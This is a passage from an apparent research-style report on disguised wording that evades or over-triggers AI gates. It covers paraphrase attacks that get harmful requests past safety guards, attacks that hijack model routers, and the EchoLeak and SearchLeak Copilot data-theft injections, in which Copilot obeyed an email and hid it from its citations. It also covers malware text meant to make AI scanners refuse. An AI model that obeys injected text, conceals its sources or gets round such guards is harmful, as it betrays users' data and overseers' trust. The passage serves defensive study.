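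Disguised text that has to work on its reader must keep its original meaning. A scam email fails if substitution turns its offer into nonsense such as "sappy motorbikes", and a disguised instruction to an AI agent is useless if substitution changes the file name or the action. But the text may not need to look natural. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared document and don't mind alterations as long as they can still read it. An AI agent may also follow an oddly worded instruction that would make a person suspicious.

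The success rate an attacker needs also varies. A 5% rate may be enough for a spammer who sends a million messages, but probably not for someone with one chance to fool one company.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. This has helped neural classifiers much less than it helped Lowd and Meek's spam filters. After Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under attack on film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to only 18.7%. On a sentence-pair task, Li and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by only half a percentage point.

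*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an earlier synonym attack, reports that adversarial training provided no robustness. Morris and colleagues also found no significant change, whether they trained on TextFooler's examples or on examples that met their stricter rules.

Unlike the attacker in the spam test, TextFooler and BERT-Attack run a new search against the retrained classifier. There are far too many possible texts to cover in training. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues calculated that replacing words with similar ones could produce 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review.

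### What a certificate guarantees

Jia and colleagues looked for a way to prove that no combination of synonym substitutions would change a classifier's verdict. They first list up to eight allowed substitutes for each word, all with similar meanings. For each number in the vector that represents a word, the method records the lowest and highest values among the original word and its substitutes. It then passes these ranges through the network to calculate the lowest and highest values each step could produce. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the method has produced a certificate, which is a proof that no combination of the allowed substitutes can change the verdict.

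Suppose a much simpler gate gives each word a value and fires when the total exceeds 3. A customer asks whether to buy shares. "Buy" and its allowed substitutes have values between 1.5 and 2, and "shares" and its substitutes have values between 2 and 3. The lowest total is 3.5, so the gate fires whichever substitutes the customer picks. If one substitute for "shares" had a value of only 1, the total could drop to 2.5 and there would be no certificate.

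In a real network the calculated ranges are often wider than the values that can actually occur, so a text without a certificate may still be safe. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training their classifiers to keep the worst case in these ranges as harmless as possible. Their best IMDB classifier was certified correct on 74.2% of reviews and labelled 75.0% correctly under an actual attack. Under attack, the same kind of classifier labelled 7.9% of reviews correctly with ordinary training and 35.2% when the training data included random substitutions. Jia and colleagues' training method also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

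The guarantee covers only listed substitutes, so it does not apply if the customer asks about "jam jars" instead of shares and "jam jars" is not on the list. It also does not cover deleted words, rephrased sentences or added words, which good word attacks rely on. Making the list longer is not a simple solution, because chains of similar words soon connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues treated similar words as identical, these chains put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including both "excellent" and "terrible".

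The classifiers in that study were also simpler than BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT with a different method, which makes random substitutions in a text, combines the classifier's predictions on the resulting versions, and uses statistics to prove that no allowed substitution could change the combined prediction. The method works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs, but the classifier has to process many versions of each text. The certificate still depends on a list of synonyms, and lexical camouflage often uses words that no such list would contain.

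### Safety guards and reworded text

Film reviews are a poor substitute for the texts that AI gates judge. More recent studies have tested guard models, which are classifiers or language models that flag harmful requests and answers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot answers and gave them to six guards. Among answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Among answers it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some of the changed ratings may have been justified. Even so, rewording mostly produced false negatives, the errors that let harmful text through a gate.

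Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. The benefit was less clear for styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. On those styles, the larger versions of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts but more of their confident "safe" ones.

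Added words can also affect a gate that checks answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes guards that treat a short refusal phrase as a sign of safety even when the harmful content is still there. The phrase has the same effect as a good word added to a spam message.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, with one falling from 64.8% to 24.1%. The new prompts presented requests as professional work, so the unfamiliar text and the professional framing may both have lowered accuracy.

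None of these results shows whether a reworded request would still get a harmful answer. Karne (2026) tested this directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne had a language model write each of 647 harmful requests in up to three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Language models checked all the versions, and people checked a sample. Karne then set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

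The model behind the guards, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both found at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request. The last column shows how many of the 344 each guard missed.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, out of 344 |
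|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 153 |

These rewordings hide a request's aim more than its topic, so they are only partly a case of lexical camouflage. But they are better evidence than a changed label alone, because the reworded requests kept their harmful effect. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge that missed fewer requests than any other guard, let through 44% of the requests that mattered most. Combining guards barely helped because they tended to miss the same requests.

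Karne also tested whether blunt wording itself triggers a guard. Karne measured the typical difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between an indirect request and its blunt version, then added that difference to the activations for indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Among indirect requests that the model would answer, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%. This suggests that the guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm, though Karne tested only one guard and does not consider the result proof.

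### What the training examples teach

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings. The guard then caught 98% of new indirect harmful requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. But it now also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training had been harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data cut these false positives to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

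Retraining also made the guard flag 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4%. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the obvious remedy, can make a guard miss indirect requests. When Karne added a standard set of these prompts to the training data of a guard trained only on the original wordings, it caught less than 4% of the indirect requests. The harmless prompts in that set were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

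*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to avoid such shortcuts by pairing each type of harmful prompt with harmless ones that keep the topic and much of the sensitive vocabulary but change the intent. The shared words then appear under both labels, so they no longer indicate which label is correct. Karne's results suggest that developers need to balance styles of wording in the same way.

Prompt injection detectors have similar trouble with both kinds of error. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven of them, including three they trained themselves. One of these three, based on a small neural model called DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 44% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. A plain classifier that weights words and word pairs caught 92% of the attacks in programming vocabulary, so a learned representation of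 meaning does not guarantee greater robustness. Shire and Kim measured only whether the attacks got past the detector, not whether a model would have obeyed them.

The most accurate of the three trained detectors scored almost 99% on F1 in the ordinary test, but it also blocked 31% of harmless prompts about subjects such as security or system instructions, taken from public collections. Raising the threshold could not solve this, because the detector gave many harmless prompts scores above 0.9, as high as those of real attacks. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 95% or more while blocking at most 10% of these prompts.

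Shire and Kim also added harmless lookalikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts written for the benchmark, which resembled the added examples, but many remained on prompts from the public collections.

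## Routers that choose which model answers

A router only chooses which model answers, usually to save money. Unlike a guard or a spam filter, it lets every text through. Elbakoury and colleagues use illustrative September 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for a top model and $0.20 for a small one. If the small model answers most questions well enough, paying 25 times as much for all of them makes little sense.

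### From a score to a model

In the simplest case, the router chooses between a strong, expensive model *M*ₛ and a weak, cheap one *M*_w. It gives each query *x* a score *S*(*x*), which should be higher the more the query needs the strong model, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

*R*(*x*) = *M*_w if *S*(*x*) < τ, and *M*ₛ if *S*(*x*) ≥ τ

The operator runs the router on a sample of typical queries and sets the threshold τ so that the desired share goes to the strong model. Scoring a query has to take much less compute than answering it, so the router is often a small classifier. Some systems try the cheaper model first and send the query to the strong model only if the first answer looks poor.

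Let ρ be the strong model's price divided by the weak model's, and φ the share of queries that go to the strong model. Compared with using the strong model for everything, Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that routing cuts the bill by a factor of

ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

With ρ = 25 and φ = 5%, routing cuts the bill by a factor of 11.4. If one user who sends 5% of all queries finds a way to get every one of them answered by the strong model, that model's share rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the operator's bill rises by about half. The formula assumes all queries are equally long. If 2% of queries go to the strong model and each uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, routing cuts the bill by a factor of only 1.46, not the 16.9 the formula gives.

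### Attacking the choice of model

Shafran and colleagues call the software that decides which models to use a control plane, a term borrowed from computer networking. A control plane has integrity if hostile queries can't subvert its decisions. Anyone can reach the strong model by asking a harder question, so the formal definition of integrity is based on the operator's policy, such as a cap ε on the share of queries sent to the strong model. An attacker succeeds by sending queries that cause the control plane to violate that policy.

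Someone who attacks a router, unlike a jailbreaker, may want a correct answer to an ordinary question, but from a model that the operator did not intend to pay for. Shafran and colleagues describe two motives, running up a company's costs and arbitrage. Arbitrage is possible when an app charges less per query than the strong model costs, which it can afford only because most queries go to the weak model. A user who gets every query sent to the strong model then pays less for the answers than the app does.

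The test used four routers from the open-source project RouteLLM, all trained on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. One router compares a query's embedding with those of earlier queries for which the better answer is known. A matrix factorization router learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the query's embedding to get a score. The other two are a BERT classifier and a small Llama model that rates each query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

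The queries came from three collections: open-ended questions, multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics problems. Shafran and colleagues set the thresholds so that about half of each collection would go to the strong model. For each router they prepared ten short pieces of text, most of which look like jumbled word fragments, and put the same piece in front of every query. On average, this moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the collection. The figure was at least 90% in ten of the twelve combinations, and no query moved the other way.

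The added text did not spoil the answers. On the mathematics problems, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. On the other two collections, the added text made little difference. The answering model occasionally remarked on the jumbled characters but still answered the question. The experiment therefore shows that the disguise changed the label without changing the effect, whereas many tests of guards show only that the label changed.

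The "strong" model here was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that kept the experiment's cost down. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of attack with GPT-4o as the strong model, and it moved 86% to 99% of the weak model's mathematics problems to GPT-4o. Readable text moved 41% to 90%. They describe this text as needing no knowledge of the router, but they used scores from the same four routers to prepare it, so an attacker without those scores might do worse.

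Telling the router outright that a query was complex worked badly. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two of them written by language models. One of the four moved nearly all queries to the strong model on the BERT router, but most had little effect or backfired. On the matrix factorization router, none of them moved any queries to the strong model, and all four moved every mathematics problem that had been going to the strong model to the weak one. These routers score the text rather than follow instructions in it, and a sentence about complexity may make a query look more like the easy ones in the training data.

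Text prepared for one router often worked on another, with an average success rate of 70%, compared with 94% when the attacker knew the target. Results varied more on commercial services, which Shafran and colleagues tested in about November 2024. On Unify, the added text moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the strong model, and the attack moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 texts moved every query to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect. These services may have changed a good deal since then.

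### Topic as a stand-in for difficulty

Routers respond to ordinary topic words as well as to jumbled word fragments, which are not quite lexical camouflage because they don't belong to any topic. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, built a benchmark called DSC (for diverse, simple and categorized) to test whether routers measure difficulty at all. Much of it is easy questions that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one. A router that measured difficulty would send these to the weak model whatever their subject.

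The table shows the share of queries each router sent to the strong model. Three routers come from RouteLLM, and the other two are commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between Llama models and one between Claude models.

| Queries | Matrix factorization | BERT | Llama classifier | Amazon, Llama models | Amazon, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | 100% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
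| Simple programming | 100% | 100% | 92% | 32% | 30% |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 7% |
| Translation | 100% | 94% | 98% | 65% | 80% |
| Writing | 20% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Harmful requests | 4% | 8% | 48% | 69% | 10% |

The BERT router sent nearly all the easy coding and mathematics questions to the strongest model, although Kassem and colleagues summarise it as sending all coding and mathematics there. It sent only 75% of a small set of harder programming questions to that model, whereas a router that measured difficulty should send harder questions there more often. Amazon's routers relied less on topic for programming questions, but still sent most one-step arithmetic to the strong model.

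The threshold may be part of the reason. Kassem and colleagues used the routers' default setting, and Shafran and colleagues had found that a threshold based on general chat sent about 98% of exam questions and mathematics problems to the strong model. A higher threshold would send more easy arithmetic to the weak model. When Kassem and colleagues raised it, the share of mathematics going to the strong model could fall from 100% to zero, but role-play and other categories also lost access to the strong model. An operator who sets one threshold for all subjects can't correct for scores that depend on the subject.

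Kassem and colleagues then added words from mathematics or programming to queries about writing, science and role-play that had been going to the weak model. This changed 98% of the routing decisions on average. This test is the closest of the router experiments to lexical camouflage, and it required only vocabulary from a favoured topic. It is also a case of over-triggering, since the added words made the router send easy queries to the strong model. The paper describes the test in a single paragraph and does not report whether the answers stayed the same, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment by Shafran and colleagues.

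### Catching rerouted queries

A common way to filter jumbled text is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then prepared new text with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none of it. The new text made the attack less reliable, but it still moved between 51% and 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model. A language model could check whether each query looks natural, or rewrite it before the router reads it, but either would add a model call to every query and reduce the savings from routing.

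Zhang and colleagues designed a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that needs less computation. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones, and a small neural network judges whether the two queries in each pair are the same kind. If the network judges them different in at least three of the four pairs, the detector blocks the new query. The check takes about 0.009 seconds. The researchers report detection accuracy above 99% on three known types of attack and four collections of queries. A perplexity filter missed all of the readable attacks, and a majority vote among the four routers stopped almost no attacks.

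These results are impressive, but the detector had trained on the same three types of attack used in the test, and only the particular pieces of added text were new to it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, between 26% and 32% of attacks succeeded, depending on the router. An attacker who could see only the detector's scores still failed every time. The tests also covered only attempts to reach the stronger model and did not include Kassem and colleagues' topic words. The detector might miss a user who works a few mathematical terms naturally into each question, because there would be no repeated piece of text to detect.

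False alarms matter too, because most users are honest. Zhang and colleagues report an average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test on 11,421 genuinely complex queries, the detector wrongly blocked about 4%. If one query in a thousand is an attack, a 2.5% false positive rate would block about 25 honest queries for every attack caught. Sending suspicious queries to the weak model might be better than blocking them, because honest users would still get an answer.

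Another defence uses the user's record instead of the text. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often and giving them a higher threshold. They did not test the idea, but rewording a query does not hide how often a user reaches the strong model. The defence works better the more queries a user sends. If 5% of ordinary queries go to the strong model, someone who reaches it with 60 queries out of 200 stands out, because the expected number is ten. Three out of ten is much weaker evidence. Among 10,000 honest users who each send ten queries, about 115 would have three or more go to the strong model by chance, and some people ask harder questions than others.

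An attacker can exploit this by opening many accounts and sending only a few queries from each, as a spammer can with test messages. Requiring payment or proof of identity would make that harder. Monitoring users therefore probably works best against someone who wants cheap access to a strong model over a long period, and worst against someone who needs only one query to be routed a particular way.

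### When the route affects safety

The attacks so far cost the operator money, and the user gets an answer that is at least as good. The consequences can be worse when a query moves from the strong model to the weak one. In the DSC tests, this happened without an attack on the router. The matrix factorization router sent 96% of 50 harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o, the strong model, refused all of these requests when they were worded plainly, though it complied with 60% of versions that used persuasion.

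The routers had probably learned from their training data to send harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues searched that data for examples similar to the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, and found close matches with the same route for 45 of them. People who compared answers may have preferred a weak model that complied to a strong one that refused, and a router trained on those preferences would learn that the weak model is good at such requests.

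An operator who monitors only average quality could miss a model's failures on one group of queries. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that meets a target of answering 99% of all queries correctly but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction. They recommend setting a separate minimum for each group of queries that matters, which helps only if the operator can tell which group a query belongs to.

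Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker steers harmful requests to the weak model. They used 250 prompts made from 50 harmful questions, some asked directly and others written as known jailbreaks. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak model, Mixtral, to 76%. They set the thresholds so that half the prompts went to each model before the attack. The table shows the most effective attack on each router.

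| Router | Prompts sent to the weak model, under attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 96% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Embedding comparison | 73% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama classifier | 67% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 61% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

On the matrix factorization router, the attack removed nearly all the protection GPT-4o had provided. The other three routers were harder to steer. The starting point is artificial, though, because an operator would not set a threshold using a collection of jailbreaks. If a router already sends almost all harmful requests to the weak model, as in the DSC tests, the attack can redirect few others. The damage also depends on the difference in how reliably the two models refuse. If the weak model refused as reliably as the strong one, the route would hardly matter for safety.

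These were laboratory tests on open-source routers. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5, but they also cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI that adding a short phrase could make GPT-5's router send a harmful request to a less secure model. Systems that route by dangerous topic, such as Claude Fable 5, deliberately use a less capable model as the safer choice. This makes sense only if that model is less able to help with the dangerous task or refuses at least as reliably.

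### When a route carries permissions

Routing can also determine what an AI agent may do. Suppose a bank's router sends questions about opening hours to an assistant with no tools, and requests about payments to an agent that can transfer money. If the payments agent makes no further checks, anyone who can change the route with a few words also gains access to the payment tool. The experiments by Shafran and colleagues and the keyword test by Kassem and colleagues show that added text can change which model answers and what that costs. Neither involved tools or permissions, so they don't show that routers controlling permissions are just as easy to manipulate, though that is a reasonable concern.

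Research on Jev comes closer. Developers use this commercial model for routing, choosing tools and screening content. Jev answers a developer's fixed question about a text by giving a probability for each option, and it doesn't write text. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found in *FlipJev* that common injected instructions, such as demands for a particular answer, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests. But adding a short text that never named the subject of the question could reverse its decision. The researchers prepared one such text for each of ten datasets, and these texts reversed an average of 43% of decisions on documents not used to prepare them. One text prepared for a question about computer science papers also reversed 90% to 100% of decisions in five other tasks.

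On two further datasets, Jev judged whether an agent had behaved safely. The added text made it approve 30% of unsafe records in one dataset and 3% in the other. This is evidence that wording can change a security decision, but the agents had already acted, so the experiment did not test whether a changed decision would let an agent do something harmful.

A safer design limits what a mistaken route can allow. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence against indirect prompt injection that sets a default rule for each value an agent passes to a tool. A language model acts as a router and can tighten or loosen these rules for each request, but loosening a rule may let in a value that an attacker supplied. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, 0.3% of attacks succeeded in one benchmark. Cheaper routers loosened the rules too readily, and between 1.6% and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. When the system ignored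 every attempt to loosen a rule, no attack succeeded with any of the routers. The attacks were not tailored to the defence, and refusing to loosen rules can prevent some legitimate work. Still, a router that can only remove permissions can't give an agent more power than the defaults allow, however a request is worded, although misleading the router can make the agent less useful.

Choosing a safer model at the start offers less protection. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested routers that pick a model on safety grounds. When test requests came from categories missing from the training data, the router usually chose the same model as an operator who had picked one in advance for every request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter hostile instructions while using tools, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, partly because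 several models already resisted nearly all the attacks. A router that reads only the user's request also chooses a model before the agent opens the email or file containing the hostile instructions.

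## EchoLeak: an email that never mentioned AI

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from any company using Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs made it public on June 11 under the name EchoLeak. Its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* puts its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it.

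### From the inbox to the company's files

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first retrieves related material from the employee's mailbox, files and chats. Outsiders can't ask Copilot questions, but they can email the employee, and Copilot searches those emails along with the company's own documents.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account of the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and followed the instructions. It put the most sensitive information it could find into its answer, and the employee's browser sent that information to the attacker. This worked because a filter for outside links missed some of them, the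 browser loaded images automatically, and a Microsoft service on the browser's list of permitted addresses passed the request on. Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question.

Aim Labs and Microsoft describe the damage differently. Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any retrieved files. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* calls this "limited" data that the victim could already open. Both descriptions can be true, because the attack could reach only what Copilot had loaded for that conversation, but that might include confidential files if the user had asked about a confidential project.

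Copilot's retriever had to select the email before Copilot could follow its instructions, and a retriever that selects texts by subject is a kind of topic gate. It would select an email about one subject only when somebody asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore made the email look like a guide to several common personnel matters, such as leave of absence, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often. So the email used two disguises, one to get retrieved and one to get past Microsoft's injection classifier.

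Ravia also tested an OpenAI embedding model and found that randomly changing a text's characters could reduce its cosine similarity with the original to 0.7. That was lower than the model's score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs did not use this in the attack because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, if any. The result still shows that copying a similarity threshold from one embedding model to another is risky, since a score of 0.7 may mean "closely related" in one and "unrelated" in the other.

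### What the classifier was meant to catch

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. According to its security documentation, XPIA classifiers in Copilot detect and block such attacks at several points. Other defences limit the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions such as sending an email.

Microsoft trained Prompt Shields, a similar classifier that it offers to other developers, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it regularly (Microsoft, 2025). A classifier trained this way learns what earlier attacks looked like, and those attacks typically address the AI directly. In their case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) expect that Copilot's classifier would have flagged an email that greeted Copilot by name, told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked it to send data to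 a web address.

Aim Labs wrote the email as if to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. They also asked the reader not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. A person would have found this request odd but understandable. Copilot followed it and left the email out of the sources it cited, so the employee had no sign that an outside message had shaped the answer.

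Ravia reports that this phrasing got the email past the classifier "easily". The attackers' explanation is probably right, but Ravia does not say how many versions they tried or whether the same email failed when it addressed Copilot. Reddy and Gujral worked from public reports and ran no experiments. Only Microsoft could say which features of the email kept its score low.

### One instruction, two possible readers

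The email is a clear case of lexical camouflage. The classifier treated it as ordinary correspondence, and Aim Labs carried the attack through to data theft, which shows that the disguised instructions still worked.

The disguise worked because the classifier checked for text addressed to a machine, while Copilot acted on any instruction it read, regardless of whom it seemed to address. The attacker could therefore remove every mention of AI without changing the instruction, since those words only identified its intended reader. By contrast, a spammer selling pills has to let the reader know that pills are for sale, and the synonym attacks on news classifiers tended to damage the meaning of the text.

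Without any mention of AI, the email looked like ordinary office mail, which is full of requests to find a file, compile figures or keep a matter quiet. A classifier that flagged every such request would block much of a company's correspondence. Ravia calls detection of such an email "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)", since a reader could easily take its instructions as meant for the employee. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish a manager's harmless request from a stranger's attack if both use the same words.

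The programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributes the problem to the language model, which receives everything it reads as one continuous text and cannot take into account where each part came from. Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a "scope violation", meaning that untrusted text led the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison doubts that this needs a new term, because he has seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He considers any system exposed if it combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out.

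### Would a better classifier have been enough?

A better classifier might well have stopped this particular email. Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that a sender outside the company asked for information that wasn't in the message. A classifier built to detect such requests could have flagged the email whether it addressed Copilot or the employee. Aim Security developed a product that takes a similar approach, so it had a commercial reason to recommend it, but the reasoning is sound.

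*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) supports the idea that the question a scanner is asked matters. It tested scanners on agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents) that tell an agent to skip the user's approval. For most scanner set-ups, between 23% and 29% of warnings were for instructions that made the agent more careful. The best set-up had an F1 score of 0.36. The language model behind the scanners scored 0.65 when it was asked directly about approval instead of whether the skill was malicious.

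A score of 0.65 still leaves many errors, and even a classifier given a better question has to answer it from the text. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that skill scanners miss many harmful instructions when the phrasing suits the rest of the skill. Scanners that miss few malicious skills also tend to flag too many harmless ones. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), the scanner with the best overall score caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones.

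Even low rates of both errors cause problems in email. Suppose a much better classifier catches 99% of disguised injections and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. A company that receives 50,000 outside emails a day would lose about 50 harmless ones daily. An attacker who sent 100 injections would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if each had an independent 1% chance. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But an attacker can vary the wording a great deal, and Ravia notes that good training data is scarce because injections can vary so much in topic, tone and language.

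After EchoLeak, researchers mostly proposed remedies other than better filters for incoming text. Reddy and Gujral recommend such filters as one layer among several. They list eight other measures and mark which steps of the attack each should stop. They expect four of the eight, none of which depends on recognising a malicious email, to prevent the final leak. Three of these restrict the web addresses that Copilot's answers can contact, and the fourth requires a person's approval.

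Reddy and Gujral's table is less reliable than it looks. A note describes its entries as results of "our tests", yet they state elsewhere that they tested nothing. They also write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but the table lists using only internal sources by default as a measure that wouldn't stop the leak. The first judgement seems better, since Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads.

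In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, says agents' basic flaw is handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Gruss wants either specific controls or a new design that separates the two. Patching alone seems slow. Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May, so the whole process took five months, which Gruss considered very long.

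Microsoft, which built the classifier, wrote a month after the disclosure that its defences do not depend on blocking every injection. It prefers measures that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and it describes detection with that kind of guarantee as an open research problem.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two kinds of protection that Microsoft was offering by August 2026. A new email filter quarantines messages that it identifies as prompt injections before they reach a mailbox. A company can also set a rule that keeps Copilot from using external email in its answers. The filter has to recognise an attack by its content, whereas the rule depends only on whether the message came from outside. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the company turned it on, but it prevents Copilot from using emails from customers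 and suppliers.

### Searching for "positive review"

Keyword searches worked better against another kind of hidden instruction, at least for a while. In June 2025, people found that several research papers posted online contained invisible text, such as white letters on a white page, telling any AI reviewer to judge the paper favourably. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a targeted search for phrases such as "positive review" found this text. The search worked because the hidden instructions used the most obvious wording.

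It therefore gives little evidence of how many papers contained instructions in less obvious words. Collu and colleagues tested whether a prompt hidden in a paper still works when its spelling is disguised. The prompt was intended to leave a traceable mark in the review. GPT-4o followed the plain version 93% of the time and the disguised versions 79% of the time. The disguises changed how the words were encoded but kept the same vocabulary. Translating the prompt into another language worked poorly.

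The search had caught authors who worded their prompts carelessly, and those prompts probably achieved nothing. Collu and colleagues inserted five of them into two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each paper repeatedly, and the ratings showed no measurable change. The team's own prompts were much more effective, raising the average rating that OpenAI's o3 model gave the same two papers from 6.4 to as much as 9.4 out of 10.

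An editor can search for any text that a human reader can't see and then check it, without having to guess its wording in advance. Spam filters can similarly count hidden content as evidence of spam. This search would not help against an email like Aim Labs', whose instructions could pass for ordinary requests even in plain view. Collu and colleagues also warn that if a language model checks the hidden text, the text may manipulate that model too.

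### SearchLeak and plain wording

A year after EchoLeak, Copilot had another serious leak, this time without the attacker needing disguised wording. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by Varonis, the data security company that discovered the flaw, describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address with the attacker's text in the place meant for a search query. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as the employee's request, searched the mailbox and leaked what it found. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

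The instruction in Varonis' example is a plain list of steps and isn't worded like office mail. Varonis mentions no classifier that the wording had to get past, and was surprised that the method worked despite the extra protections in the business version of Copilot. The instruction looked legitimate however it was phrased because it came through Copilot's search box, where users enter their requests.

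Varonis advises security teams to watch for Copilot links that contain suspicious code or instructions. This may catch copies of the published attack, but like a search for "positive review", it can miss instructions that are worded differently. A control on outgoing data would not depend on the wording. In SearchLeak, as in EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that the browser had permission to contact, and Varonis states that the attack would have failed without that step.

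SearchLeak also shows how a check on origin can fail. Phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because its address belonged to Microsoft, but the attacker had written the request in that address.

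## Malware that added weapons text to make AI scanners refuse

In June 2026, malware writers put requests for help with nuclear and biological weapons into malicious software packages. The text did nothing when the software ran and was apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse the file. If so, real criminals were trying to exploit over-triggering. Aim Labs used the opposite method when it got its email past Microsoft's classifier by leaving out every mention of AI.

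### The packages

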